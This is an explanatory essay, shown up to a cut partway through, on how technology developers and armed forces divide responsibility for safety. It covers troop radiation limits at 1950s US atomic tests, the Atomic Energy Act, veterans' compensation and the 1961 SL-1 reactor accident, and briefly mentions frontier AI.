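# How technology developers and armed forces divide responsibility for safety, from atomic tests to frontier AI

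## What is divided between a developer and a military user

Armed forces design few of the hazardous technologies they use. A civilian agency, laboratory or company (the developer) usually designs them, and an army, navy or air force (the military user) operates them. The two have to settle how much danger is acceptable, who may exceed that limit, and who is accountable to the people harmed. Since the 1940s they have had to settle this for atomic bombs, reactors, weapons software and converted airliners. In 2026 the same division of responsibility led to a public dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon).

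Many of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so a civilian safety limit often exists before an armed force adopts them. A safety limit is a stated bound on exposure, operation or use, such as a radiation dose, a maximum running time or a forbidden task. The military user may inherit a limit set for factory workers or airline passengers and find that it hinders military operations.

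The developer and the armed force each have part of the knowledge that a good decision needs. The developer knows the hazard because its staff ran the tests and saw the failures. The armed force knows the mission and commands the people exposed, who cannot resign as a civilian worker can. It may think a larger risk worth taking because losing a battle is worse. *The Bomb Tests*, a chapter by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a US government panel of the 1990s, gives a blunt example from a Pentagon medical meeting in 1950. One participant argued that many men would not return from atomic missions anyway, so a cancer 20 years later was "just of no significance to us". That argument is callous, though not irrational, for a crew with poor odds of surviving the week, but it makes no sense for a training exercise, from which nearly everyone comes home.

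### Five questions and a drum of solvent

Five questions separate the parts of the problem:

1. Who sets the limit?
2. Who may exceed it?
3. Who must be told?
4. Who measures the exposure and keeps the records?
5. Who pays for harm?

A hypothetical case illustrates the division. A chemical company makes a solvent for cleaning engine parts. A civilian regulator, relying largely on the company's toxicology, limits workers' exposure to 50 parts per million in the air over an eight-hour shift. An army wants its mechanics to use the solvent at night in closed tents, so the enemy won't see their lights, and the air in those tents reaches 150 parts per million. The company's toxicologists know that this level causes headaches within hours and may damage the liver over years, while the army's officers know the danger to a crew whose vehicle isn't repaired.

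Under American rules, who sets the limit depends on where the work happens and who does it. *Definitions*, part of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules for federal workplaces, counts vehicle repair as ordinary industrial work even when the Defense Department does it. It counts field manoeuvres as "uniquely military" and excludes them from the rules. Its definition of "employee" also excludes members of the armed forces. A civilian mechanic in a depot therefore works under the civilian limit, while the army has to set its own limit for a soldier doing the same job on manoeuvres.

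American forces have such numbers in a December 2013 guide, now under revision, which sets out exposure guidelines for chemicals in air, water and soil at deployment sites. It is available on Health.mil's *Health Risk Assessment, Surveillance & Management* page. A military limit looser than the civilian one can be defensible. The National Research Council's *Review of the Army's Technical Guides on Assessing and Managing Chemical Hazards* (2004) repeated the council's earlier advice that emergencies can call for guidelines that permit some toxic response but still protect people from incapacitation or irreversible injury. By that test, the headaches in the tent might be acceptable, but the liver damage would not be.

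Then someone has to decide whether the mechanics may exceed even the military limit. If any sergeant can give permission, the limit is only advice. The National Research Council describes Army doctrine as placing risk decisions "at the appropriate level in the chain of command", a phrase that doesn't specify the level. The US Navy is stricter about exemptions from OSHA's rules. According to the Naval Safety Command's *Military unique designation* (2025), only the head of that command can exempt a unit on the ground that its work is uniquely military, and the Navy had approved just four such operations, all connected with shipyards. Risk acceptance is the Pentagon's term for a named official's formal decision to operate with a known residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all chosen precautions.

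A Navy unit that wants an exemption must also explain why it cannot comply, how it will manage the risk, and how it will give lasting notice to the people affected. Those requirements cover the mechanics in the tent but not the manufacturer, which also has reason to be told. If the company never learns that the army works at three times the civilian limit, its toxicologists cannot warn of effects that appear only at that level.

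The later questions depend on measurement. Without air samples and a record of each worker's exposure, nobody can connect a mechanic's liver disease with one winter's work. Whoever keeps the records may also have an interest in what they contain. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found a 1952 letter in which the Defense Department asked for comments on an Army proposal to stop keeping detailed records of soldiers' radiation exposure. According to the letter, the records were originally meant to protect the government if large numbers of veterans sued, but the veterans would have needed the same records to make their case.

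The sick mechanic might claim a disability benefit, sue the company, or get no compensation. The company will say that the army ignored the label, and the army will say that it relied on the firm that knew the product best. Expectations about who will pay also affect earlier decisions, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has more reason to press for a low limit and good records than one the law protects.

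### The instruments that allocate responsibility

Developers and armed forces divide responsibility for these matters mainly through statute, custody of the object, specification, contract, operational doctrine and liability law. Most cases involve several of these.

A statute is the strongest way to divide responsibility, because a legislature can bind both the army and the company, give a named body the power to set limits, and make a breach a crime. But legislators write statutes before they know what the technology will do. The U.S. Congress acknowledged in the opening lines of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy, so any law on it would be "subject to revision from time to time". Legislators also tend to exempt military operations, and the hard cases then fall within those exemptions.

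Custody means physical possession. A developer that still holds the object can refuse to hand it over, which is a more dependable power than a right to complain afterwards. A company selling solvent to an army loses that power once the drums are on an army lorry. A military can have custody of a weapon without having the authority to use it. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the American military held nearly every nuclear weapon in the stockpile from Eisenhower's presidency onward, but could not use one without the President's direct or delegated authority.

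A specification is the written description of what a product must do and withstand. The army can use it to remove a hazard cheaply, by asking for a less toxic solvent or a sealed washing cabinet before anything is built. But it covers only the conditions its writers imagined, which may not have included the closed tent. A contract can also cover how the product is used. The company can require training, ask for exposure reports, or forbid use in enclosed spaces. However, a contract binds only the parties who sign it, and the mechanic is not one of them. If the army breaks the terms, the company can usually claim money or stop deliveries, but only after the mechanics have breathed the vapour.

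Outsiders have least say over operational doctrine, an armed force's official teaching on how its units fight and use their equipment. Before a 1953 exercise that placed troops near atomic explosions in Nevada, the Pentagon proposed to take full responsibility for the soldiers' safety. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the test site, kept its authority over general safety there but let the Pentagon take responsibility for the troops in the manoeuvre areas. In the letter that ACHRE reproduces, the AEC explained that the Defense Department must determine both the doctrine for atomic weapons and the hazards of training for their use. The AEC added that it thought its own safety limits realistic, and asked for a copy of the safety plan to see by how much the exercise exceeded them, but it had no right to stop the manoeuvres.

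Doctrine cannot eliminate a physical hazard. Training mechanics to hold their breath near an open drum of solvent, for example, does not make the solvent less toxic. According to a briefing for the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) on the Pentagon's system-safety standard, no amount of doctrine, training, warning or protective equipment can lower the probability of a mishap to level F, the level for hazards that engineers have eliminated.

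Courts assign liability last, after an injury has occurred. They can order compensation but cannot undo the injury, and they depend on whatever records the parties chose to keep. The prospect of paying damages can make developers careful years in advance, but the law may shield a supplier that built what the government ordered.

The newest technology these instruments cover is the frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A company trains it on vast amounts of text, images and code, and the same model can draft a letter, write software or sort intelligence reports. A bomb or an aircraft has a narrower range of uses and changes slowly after delivery, whereas engineers can alter a delivered model, sometimes within days. The developer can also train the model to decline certain requests, which builds those limits into the product instead of leaving them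 as written instructions to the user.

### Why Congress gave the atom to civilians

The first large modern case of this division began with a law. During the Second World War, the US Army was both developer and user. Its Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves, built the atomic bombs that Army aircraft dropped on Japan. After the war, President Harry Truman raised the question of who should own the technology next in a message to Congress on October 3, 1945 (Truman Library, 1945). He described atomic energy as a power "so full of potential danger" and equally full of promise, and asked for a commission to take over the plants, materials and research for military, industrial, scientific and medical purposes alike.

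The first bill, May-Johnson, would have kept much of the wartime arrangement. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, traces it to a draft with a strong military presence on a nine-member board. Groves supported the bill. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer and perhaps others had misgivings. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites objected. They had put up with military control of research during the war but saw no case for it in peacetime, when they thought scientists should again exchange results freely. They particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Their campaign slowed the bill, and Truman dropped it late in 1945.

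Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill on December 20. Truman backed its main principle in a February 1946 letter (Truman Library, 1946). He wrote that the commission should be "composed exclusively of civilians", though former officers could serve, and that the government should be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Groves objected to the small military role and, most relevant here, to civilian custody of the weapons. According to the Nuclear Museum, McMahon had wanted to exclude the military from the commission's affairs entirely, but Groves won a partial concession by persuading Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board. Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946, and the AEC took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

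Defenders of civilian control had based their case on scientific freedom, the atom's potential civilian uses and an American tradition of keeping soldiers out of government. Radiation doses to troops hardly figured in that debate, and the Act reflects this. It transferred all atomic weapons and their parts to the AEC, along with the plants and the fissionable material. It also made it a crime for any "person", defined to include government agencies, to manufacture or acquire an atomic weapon without authority, so the ban applied to the Army. The AEC could issue health standards for the use of nuclear materials. It was therefore developer, owner and safety regulator, three roles that no company selling to the Pentagon has combined since.

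The armed forces kept several ways to influence the AEC. The head of its Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces, and the Act let active or retired Army and Navy officers take the post. The Military Liaison Committee, made up of War and Navy Department representatives, had a right to be consulted on the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs. If it thought an AEC decision harmed the services, it could take the matter to the two service secretaries, and either could appeal to the President, whose decision was final. The President could also order the AEC to deliver weapons or material to the forces for whatever use he thought national defence required.

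In the Act, Congress instructed the AEC to recall fissionable material from any applicant, such as a research laboratory, that failed to observe the AEC's safety standards, but attached no such condition to what the President sent to the armed forces. Congress also did not specify whether the AEC's health standards would bind a general whose soldiers stood near an AEC explosion. The AEC was responsible for operating the test sites safely, and the military for the safety of its troops. ACHRE found that the two were left to settle between themselves what "safe" meant for the people present. In Nevada they settled on a higher radiation limit for soldiers than for the AEC's workers.

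## Radiation limits for troops at American bomb tests, 1951 to 1962

The AEC's own staff at the Nevada site were limited to 3 roentgens (R) in any thirteen weeks. The roentgen measures exposure to X-rays and gamma rays. One roentgen of gamma rays gives a person a dose of roughly one rem, an older unit that weights each type of radiation, including neutrons, by the harm it does to the body. The National Committee on Radiation Protection, a private organisation, had set the 3 R limit for occupational exposure. It was well below any dose that experts expected to make a person ill within weeks, which left some margin against slower harm, such as cancer, that they understood less well.

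The AEC relaxed this limit for its own people before the Pentagon asked it to relax anything for soldiers. ACHRE found that in 1951 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory asked Shields Warren, director of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, for "official but unpublicized authority" to let test staff receive 3.9 R. Warren agreed but warned that his division did not take excesses lightly. *Operation UPSHOT-KNOTHOLE, 1953* (Ponton, Massie and colleagues, 1982), a history written for the Pentagon, reports that radiation-protection bodies recommended a limit of 0.3 R a week at the time, which adds up to 3.9 R over thirteen weeks. By 1953 the AEC was applying the 3.9 R limit to the whole test organisation.

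### From seven miles to two

Soon after Warren's decision, the Army brought troops to the site for Exercise Desert Rock I, the first in a series of exercises based at Camp Desert Rock, just outside the boundary. In these exercises, soldiers learned about atomic weapons and practised tactics for a battlefield where one had been used. At Desert Rock I, the troops stayed seven miles from the explosion, the distance the AEC required of its own staff.

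Early in 1952 the Pentagon asked the AEC to endorse a distance of 7,000 yards, about four miles, for troops at Desert Rock IV. The AEC's Division of Military Application, led by a military officer, was willing. Warren, the AEC's senior medical official, dissented on safety grounds. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, settled the dispute by telling the Pentagon that the Commission "would enter no objection" if the troops took proper precautions. His answer set aside Warren's advice and left the decision with the Pentagon, but it stopped short of approval, so the AEC did not have to declare four miles safe.

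In an internal review of Desert Rock IV, the Division of Military Application generally supported the manoeuvres but questioned whether it was wise to depart from the AEC's standard, and raised the possibility of "delayed" casualties. The Pentagon commissioned a study of how close troops should come to a detonation in a peacetime exercise. Its report, in December 1952, recommended allowing soldiers higher doses than the AEC allowed its staff, because soldiers would receive them "very infrequently". The report acknowledged that nobody had proved small doses harmless, though there was also no evidence that doses within certain limits had injured anyone.

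The argument from infrequency has some merit. An AEC employee who received 3.9 R every quarter would accumulate more than 15 R in a year, and might do the same the next year, while most soldiers saw one or two explosions and went home. If only the total dose matters, a soldier who receives 6 R once is safer than that employee. But John Bugher, who by 1953 held Warren's post, wrote in *Interpretation of the Standards of Radiological Exposure* (1953) that bodily injury depends strongly on how fast the dose arrives, so the National Committee wanted a lower total for people who received most of it quickly. A soldier in a trench received his dose within a few hours. The argument also depends on someone counting each soldier's exposures, since otherwise nobody knows whether they are infrequent.

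The distances between troops and explosions kept shrinking. At three of the tower explosions of spring 1953, Army manoeuvre troops crouched in trenches 3,500 to 4,000 yards (about two miles) away, according to *Analysis of Radiation Exposure for Maneuver Units* (Edwards, Goetz and Klemm, 1985), a reconstruction of the soldiers' doses. A few volunteer officers went to 2,000 yards.

### The AEC's letter on Desert Rock V

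Those 1953 manoeuvres were part of Desert Rock V, which ran alongside a series of eleven explosions called Upshot-Knothole. For this exercise, the AEC kept responsibility for general safety at the site but left the safety of troops in the manoeuvre areas to the Pentagon, "including establishment of a suitable safety criteria". That phrase mattered most because it let the Army choose the troops' radiation limit rather than only enforce one the AEC had chosen.

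By giving operational doctrine as its reason, the AEC handed over a medical judgement along with a tactical one. It had no claim to decide the tactical question of how close infantry should be to an atomic explosion before attacking. But it was then the main source of expertise on the physics and medicine needed to judge how much radiation a soldier would receive at a given distance and what it might do to him twenty years later.

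A narrower arrangement was possible, because the AEC was already using one for the Air Force pilots who flew through the clouds after each shot to collect samples. Ponton and colleagues report that in December 1952, planners from the Air Force, the AEC and Los Alamos calculated that a pilot would probably accumulate 5.8 R over the coming series. They kept the 3.9 R limit and arranged for two groups of pilots. Although the pilots were military men doing a military job, their mission had to stay within the AEC's limit. The AEC could have treated the infantry the same way, by capping everyone's dose and leaving the Army to plan any manoeuvre that stayed under the cap.

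The AEC warned that an operation exceeding its limits "may become a hazardous one", but it asked only for a copy of the exercise director's safety plan. Even without a veto, the AEC's specialists could use the plan to catch a mistake in the calculations, warn the exercise director, or take their concern to Washington. They would also have written proof that they had given a warning. However, the AEC asked only for the doses the Army intended, not the doses the soldiers received, which in 1953 depended on the wind and on explosions larger than expected. Receiving the plan also meant that the AEC could no longer plead ignorance, even though it had no power to stop the exercise.

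In the letter, the AEC claims no right to stop the manoeuvres, but in practice it had some power over them. Ponton and colleagues write that the Army's rules for placing troops were "subject to AEC approval", and that the AEC's Test Manager, the senior official on the site, reviewed and approved the special limit for volunteer officers. The Test Manager also decided whether each shot went ahead, so he could in principle have refused to fire a bomb while troops were too close.

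The chain of command made such a refusal unlikely. The Test Manager, the AEC's representative on the site, could refuse the Army's requests about its soldiers, but under an agreement dated February 16, 1953, he answered to a military commander in all matters of Defense Department participation. That commander led the field organisation of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the Pentagon's main nuclear weapons agency. On everything else the Test Manager answered to the AEC's director of military application, who was also a military officer.

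### "Command responsibility"

In September 1953, after the series had ended, Bugher wrote to a committee studying the proving ground that exceeding the permissible limit was a matter of "command responsibility". The plans for recent series let the Test Director exceed it, and accept "an unknown increase in hazard", if finishing the operation required it. A figure such as 20 R for pilots on a particular mission set how far the commander might depart from the standard, but did not change what counted as safe.

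Under the AEC's system, 3.9 R remained the limit, and whoever let an employee receive 5.9 R had to take responsibility for the exception. The Army had replaced that limit with a higher one, so a soldier who received 5.9 R was within the rules, and no commander had to sign for his exposure or explain why the mission justified it.

Exceptions to exposure limits tend to multiply. By Bugher's figures, about 1 per cent of test staff exceeded 3.9 R in the 1952 series and nearly 4 per cent in 1953. According to ACHRE, Thomas Shipman, head of the health division at Los Alamos, complained later in the decade about commanders who could absolve "our radiologic sins" with a stroke of the pen. He did not believe that an order could undo an overexposure.

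Bugher also worried about the law. He was confident that nobody would suffer significant injury at the doses test staff were receiving, and thought this would probably hold at two or three times the limit. But he added that no dose was low enough to rule out injury, and that the AEC's legal position "at once deteriorates" if it deliberately departed from a reasonable reading of the accepted limit. This suggests a more self-interested motive for the letter on Desert Rock V. The AEC would be less exposed to lawsuits over breaking its own limit if another department set a separate one for troops. This motive is a guess, because Bugher was writing about test staff, some months after the AEC had handed over responsibility for the troops.

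Bugher's memo also leaves out soldiers. He divided people into test staff, who had accepted some exposure by taking the job, and families living near the site, who had not. He thought the families should have a much lower limit, and proposed 3.9 R a year for them and 3.9 R a quarter for staff. Soldiers were adults and would be there only briefly, but they were under orders and had not chosen their exposure any more than the families had. The Army allowed them 6 R, more than Bugher proposed for either group in the same period.

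### What happened in the spring of 1953

The Army issued its limits on February 5. They distinguished prompt radiation, which a bomb gives off at the moment it explodes, from residual radiation, which lingers in fallout and in the soil. This is how the rules for different people on the same site compared:

| Group | Gamma radiation limit | Film badges |
|---|---|---|
| AEC test organisation | 3.9 R for the series | One for each person entering a radiation area |
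| Desert Rock troops and observers | 6 R for the series, with at most 3 R prompt | One each at the first two shots, then one or two per platoon, or one per busload of observers |
| Volunteer officers | 10 R per shot, with at most 5 R prompt, and 25 R in all | Readings survive for two of their three shots |

The volunteers were trained staff officers who calculated the effects of an explosion, worked out the nearest safe distance, and then watched from there. They did this at three shots, and each time conditions differed from the forecast. At the shot called Nancy, part of the cloud blew towards their trench. At Badger, the radiation in the trench reached 30 to 50 R an hour, and they had to leave.

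Simon, on April 25, was worse. Its yield was 43 kilotons, significantly more than expected, and the wind shifted as the bomb exploded. Eight officers were in a trench 2,000 yards away. Seconds after the burst, one of them measured 100 R an hour, enough to reach the 10 R allowance in six minutes, though the rate fell to 20 or 25 R an hour within a minute. Seven of the eight received more than 10 R. One officer who attended all three shots accumulated 26.6 R, which also exceeded the limit for the whole exercise.

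These figures come from chest-worn film badges, which did not register neutrons. According to a declassified Pentagon memo cited by ACHRE, the volunteers' badges averaged 14 R, but their true dose was probably "24 rem initial gamma plus neutron radiation". The 10 R limit had come with a written assurance that nobody intended the exposures to injure the officers. The assurance was no doubt sincere, but the officers' safety depended on the bomb's yield, which nobody could guarantee.

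The ordinary troops fared better. During the Marines' manoeuvre at Badger, monitors halted one battalion within 500 yards because dosimeters read more than 3 R. By the time the men left the trench area, some badges read as high as 7.1 R. At Nancy, the rules barred troops from crossing the line where radiation reached 2.5 R an hour. Edwards and colleagues report that soldiers reached an area of 14 R an hour before monitors stopped them, and that commanders had some difficulty getting them out. At 14 R an hour, a soldier would reach a 6 R limit in about 26 minutes.

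The Army then loosened its own controls. For Grable, the test of an atomic artillery shell in May, it dropped the fixed line, apparently because the line had kept troops from moving freely around the displays of damaged equipment. It told the commanders of the two battalion combat teams to keep each man's total dose below 6 rem, but set no radiation intensity at which troops had to turn back. In under four months, the decision about how much radiation a soldier could walk into had passed from the Army's central staff to field officers whose main job that morning was to take an objective. Some of the units at Grable nevertheless received the lowest doses of the series.

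According to the reconstruction by Edwards and colleagues, no Army or Air Force manoeuvre unit at the five shots they studied received more than 3.1 rem, which is below both the Army's limit and the AEC's. For most of the infantry, then, the Army hardly used the extra allowance it had negotiated. This counts in the Army's favour on harm, but it also weakens the case for a separate limit, because the troops could have carried out nearly the same exercise under the AEC's rules if the Army had been willing to stop a few units sooner and leave out the volunteers.

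### A Navy proposal that doctors stopped

In 1952 the Navy, also wanting realistic training, considered spraying radioactive material onto ships so that crews could practise working in contamination. Its Bureau of Medicine told the chief of naval operations that it fully appreciated the need for realism but could not approve loose radioactive material, because sailors might take it into their bodies and the danger could outweigh the benefit. The bureau would accept only the sealed sources that the Navy already used in basic training.

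The two cases differ. Radioactive material inside the body keeps irradiating it, whereas soldiers at Desert Rock received nearly all their dose from outside. The Navy could also use a sealed source instead, but an atomic explosion has no such substitute. Still, the comparison suggests that protecting servicemen did not require a civilian agency. The Bureau of Medicine belonged to the Navy and had every reason to care about readiness, but it could end the matter with a medical objection, which Warren could not do in 1952.

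### Who wore a badge

According to Pentagon data from 1994, only 2,282 of the 17,062 participants in the 1953 series, about 13 per cent, are known to have had film badges. Under the Army surgeon general's policy, nobody had to report a one-time exposure, so individual badges seemed unnecessary. Ponton and colleagues add that the Army cut the number of badges after the second shot to ease the workload of the signal unit that processed them. There were also too few pocket dosimeters.

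A single badge then stood for the average dose of a platoon. This is reasonable if the men stay together on evenly contaminated ground, but fallout is uneven, and one man's badge can't show that another spent ten minutes somewhere more radioactive. On the AEC's side of the same site, clerks recorded each person's name and badge number, kept a running total, and published a weekly list of everyone above 2 R. As a result, a physicist who fell ill in 1975 could look up his dose, while an infantryman who had stood in the same valley usually couldn't.

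In 1973 a fire at a records centre in St Louis destroyed 13 to 17 million Army personnel files, including many from the test years. By 1982 researchers had found names for 54 per cent of the estimated 21,000 Defense Department participants in the 1953 test series, and both a name and a badge reading for about 10 per cent.

Officials had expected the claims. After the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll contaminated a fleet of target ships, Stafford Warren, the operation's medical director, predicted "difficult and expensive medico legal problems". According to ACHRE, the head of the Veterans Administration (VA) met the services' medical chiefs and General Groves in August 1947. Groves was reportedly very much afraid of claims from men who had been at Bikini. A resulting committee recommended that the VA create an atomic medicine division and keep its existence confidential while publicising a programme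 on medical radioisotopes.

The VA's inspector general later investigated and concluded that the division never became active. Yet in 1959 the VA commended George Lyon, its specialist in atomic medicine, for maintaining classified records "essential to proper evaluation" of radiation claims, and ACHRE could not find out what those records were. The government foresaw lawsuits in 1947, but in 1953 it was issuing one badge per platoon. It is unclear whether anyone connected the badge policy with the risk of lawsuits, and the shortage of equipment and clerks may be enough to explain the policy.

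### How many deaths to expect

According to the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Army's exercise director was still responsible for the troops' safety in 1957, but the Army had lowered their limit to 5 R in any six months. American atmospheric testing ended on November 3, 1962. By then about 220,000 military personnel had taken part in at least one test.

ACHRE estimated the harm with a simple multiplication. The film badges that do exist averaged about 0.6 rem, and most radiation scientists accepted a lifetime risk of about 8 fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem, meaning 10,000 people receiving one rem each, or any equivalent combination:

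220,000 people × 0.6 rem × 8 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 106 deaths

About 48,000 of these people would be expected to die of cancer anyway. Chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 220, its square root, so even a perfect count of deaths could not detect an extra 106. Random variation in the underlying studies could put the risk figure off by a factor of about 1.4, which gives a range of roughly 75 to 150 extra deaths, and there are further uncertainties that nobody has quantified. The average dose may be less reliable than the risk figure, since it assumes that the men with badges were typical of those without. If the true average were twice as high, the expected number of extra deaths would also double.

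By the same risk figure, a soldier who received the full 6 R allowed had about a 1 in 200 chance of dying from a cancer caused by the exposure. The chance was about 1 in 50 for a volunteer who received 24 rem and about 1 in 2,000 for a soldier who received the average dose.

On these numbers the Army has a respectable defence. During the Korean War it was preparing for a kind of battle that no army had fought, and it had reason to want soldiers to see an atomic explosion before they had to fight near one. It set out to prevent acute radiation injury and almost entirely succeeded. Only about 1,200 participants in all the tests, roughly half of 1 per cent, received more than 5 rem, the annual occupational limit in the 1990s. The Army also set its limit at one-sixteenth of the most aggressive recommendation it received. Brigadier General James Cooney had advised abandoning "infinitesimal" industrial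 limits and accepting 100 R in a single exposure, which by the same arithmetic carries about a 1 in 12 chance of a fatal cancer.

But a low average dose does not show that the Army and the AEC made the decision well. Officials in 1952 did not have the risk figure, and said so. They were right about acute illness, which they understood, but were guessing about cancer. The evidence that doses were low also comes largely from the few soldiers whose doses were measured.

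### What the health studies found

The first sign of harm came from Smoky, a 1957 test that was the most powerful tower shot ever fired in Nevada. In 1980 the Centers for Disease Control reported nine cases of leukaemia among 3,224 participants. A later report raised the count to ten, against four expected from national rates. Radiation is a plausible cause, because it induces leukaemia more readily than most other cancers and the disease appears soon after exposure. If four cases are expected, chance alone produces ten or more about once in 120 trials.

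Other evidence weighs against radiation as the cause. The measured doses at Smoky were too low to explain the excess, and there was no excess of other cancers. Researchers counted 112 cancers in total, where they expected 117.5. Smoky was also one of many shots, and anyone who studies enough groups will eventually find a cluster by chance. The badges may have missed high doses in the few men who fell ill, or the cluster may be a coincidence. ACHRE did not settle which explanation was correct.

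The National Academy of Sciences tried to settle the question in 1985 with a larger study of 46,186 men from five test series. It confirmed the leukaemia excess at Smoky but found no excess in any series as a whole, and no consistent pattern in other cancers. It later emerged that the study had included 4,500 men who had never been at a test and left out 15,000 who had. Including unexposed men tends to hide a real effect because it dilutes the exposed group. Poor records had thus damaged the research as well as individual claims. In 1995 the Institute of Medicine judged the dose estimates proposed for a follow-up study unsuitable, but thought a usable system for reconstructing doses was feasible.

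Some studies with better comparison groups still had ambiguous results. In one, researchers compared 8,554 Navy veterans of a 1958 Pacific test series with veterans who had not been at a test, which avoids comparing fit young recruits with the general public. Overall mortality was 10 per cent higher among the participants. Cancers of the digestive organs killed 66 of them, against 44.9 expected, and the 1,094 men with doses above 1 rem had 42 per cent more cancers of all kinds. But risk did not clearly rise with dose, as it would be expected to do if radiation were the cause.

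A large study of British participants in tests in Australia found 28 cases of leukaemia and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, against 6 in a matched comparison group. Most of the gap arose because the comparison group's rate was far below the national rate, which nobody has explained. The participants' rate was only slightly above it. A Canadian study of 954 men found no difference, but it was large enough to detect only a very large one.

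These results rule out a catastrophe, but they can't distinguish ACHRE's estimate of about 106 deaths from none, or from several times as many. Better statistics can't replace the missing dose readings for troops who had no radiation badges in 1953.

### Paying the veterans

A veteran with cancer therefore could not know whether the tests had caused it, since researchers could not determine even whether they had caused cancer among the troops as a group. For years the VA rejected some claims because, it said, the men had not been exposed to unsafe levels of radiation, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government had set the limit, run the exercise and kept the records, and it was citing low doses against people whose doses it had mostly not measured. Veterans could not easily sue the companies that helped to run the tests either, because Congress shielded those companies by statute.

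In 1978 the Defense Nuclear Agency set up a review to identify test participants and estimate their doses. *For the Record* (Gladeck and Johnson, 1996) describes the review in detail. Where badge readings were missing, researchers used readings from comrades who had worn badges or reconstructed a dose from the unit's movements and surveys of the ground. The review also addressed who must be told. Lieutenant Colonel Edwin Still, a biomedical adviser, circulated form letters for two groups, the volunteer officers and people with doses above 5 rem, to inform them that the Pentagon was examining their exposure records. For the 1953 volunteers, this was at least 25 years after the tests.

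Congress passed two laws that dealt with the missing records in different ways. The Veterans' Dioxin and Radiation Exposure Compensation Standards Act of 1984 covered claims for radiation-related disabilities among men exposed at atmospheric tests. Such claims depend heavily on the dose, and so on the records. Under the Radiation-Exposed Veterans Compensation Act of 1988, a veteran who had been at a designated event and developed a designated disease, such as certain cancers, could receive benefits without proving that radiation had caused the disease.

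The 1988 rule pays some people whose cancers had nothing to do with the tests. If ACHRE's estimate is about right, it pays many more of these people than people harmed by the radiation, because cancers from other causes vastly outnumber those the radiation caused. Congress accepted this; the alternative was to make each veteran prove a dose that the Army had decided not to record. The presumption instead placed the expense of the missing records on the government, which had saved money and effort by not issuing badges.

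The disputes continued after the 1988 law. The VA interpreted the law as also covering troops who had occupied Hiroshima and Nagasaki after the war, and a later statute gave the Justice Department a role in radiation compensation. But veterans and widows told ACHRE in the 1990s that the list of diseases was too short, that the laws left out people exposed in settings other than atmospheric tests, and that pursuing a claim took too much time and money. Many still had to establish what had happened to them, using private letters and the memories of other men in the unit where official files were inadequate, missing or wrong.

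## Reactors and nuclear weapons in military hands, 1953 to today

The AEC's letter on Desert Rock V at least specified who was responsible for the soldiers in the trenches. Eight years later, after an explosion at a small reactor in Idaho killed three servicemen, investigators had to work out who had been responsible for the reactor's safety.

The reactor, called SL-1, was a prototype for plants that would spare the Army from shipping diesel fuel to the Arctic. In the 1950s dozens of radar stations around the Arctic Circle watched for Soviet bombers, and each needed diesel for heat and electricity. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, an official history, the Army wanted a nuclear plant that would fit into cargo planes in three or four pieces, that soldiers could assemble in hours, and that would run for three years on one load of fuel. In September 1955 the Pentagon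 asked the AEC to build one, and Argonne National Laboratory designed and tested the prototype for the AEC. In February 1959 Argonne handed the plant over to Combustion Engineering, a private company under contract to the AEC. The company ran the reactor with a crew of servicemen and trained more servicemen for the Arctic.

The Army's need for a small plant made SL-1's design hazardous before soldiers began operating it. Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, so operators start a reactor by raising the rods and stop it by lowering them. Argonne had left room in SL-1 for 59 fuel elements and nine rods, then found that 40 elements and five rods would do. In such a small core, the central rod had an unusually large effect, and lifting it could start the chain reaction even with the other four rods fully lowered. Tardiff (1962), in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1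 Accidents*, traced this to a deliberate effort to keep the core small for remote sites.

### The night of January 3, 1961

Combustion Engineering shut the reactor down on December 23, 1960, for Christmas and annual maintenance. On January 3 the day shift, with the company's supervisors present, put wires into the core to measure neutron levels. Crews had disconnected the control rods from their motors to make room for this work, and the evening shift had to reconnect them, which meant lifting each rod about three inches by hand. The three servicemen on that shift, a supervisor, an operator-mechanic and a trainee, were the only people at the plant.

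At 9:01 p.m. the chain reaction released so much heat, in about four thousandths of a second, that the water around the fuel flashed into steam. The steam drove a seven-foot column of water against the lid of the reactor vessel, and the blow threw the vessel nine feet into the air. Two of the men died at once, and the third died of a head wound about two hours later.

The AEC's general manager appointed a board of investigation the next day. Its report, which Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published in *SL-1 Accident* (1961), did not establish what had started the explosion. The board calculated that someone would have had to raise the central rod about 16 inches to start a chain reaction, and then another six to eight inches, at roughly two feet per second, to cause an explosion of that size. It thought this was unlikely by accident unless the rod had stuck and then come free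 while one or more men were pulling hard on it. It had no direct evidence that this had happened, but it found every other explanation less plausible.

The training procedure for this job limited the lift to four inches but did not explain why. A man who knows that a 16-inch lift can start the reactor has good reason to stop and ask for help when a rod sticks. If he knows only the four-inch rule, he may think that pulling too hard will at worst damage a part. The board found no evidence that the crew had departed from the prescribed method, and the two qualified men had done the same job at least four times before.

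### What the operators and the AEC knew

The reactor had been deteriorating for months. Thin strips of boron on the fuel elements were supposed to absorb surplus neutrons while the fuel was fresh, but an inspection in August 1960 found that large pieces of the strips were missing. Combustion Engineering estimated the loss at roughly 18 per cent of the boron, because the core had become about 2 per cent more reactive than predicted and the full supply of boron was thought to lower reactivity by about 11 per cent (2 ÷ 11). According to Tardiff, operators had to raise the central rod 19.2 inches to start a chain reaction early in the core's life, but only 14.3 inches by September 1960. In November they inserted sheets of cadmium, another neutron absorber, which offset about one percentage point of the increase in reactivity.

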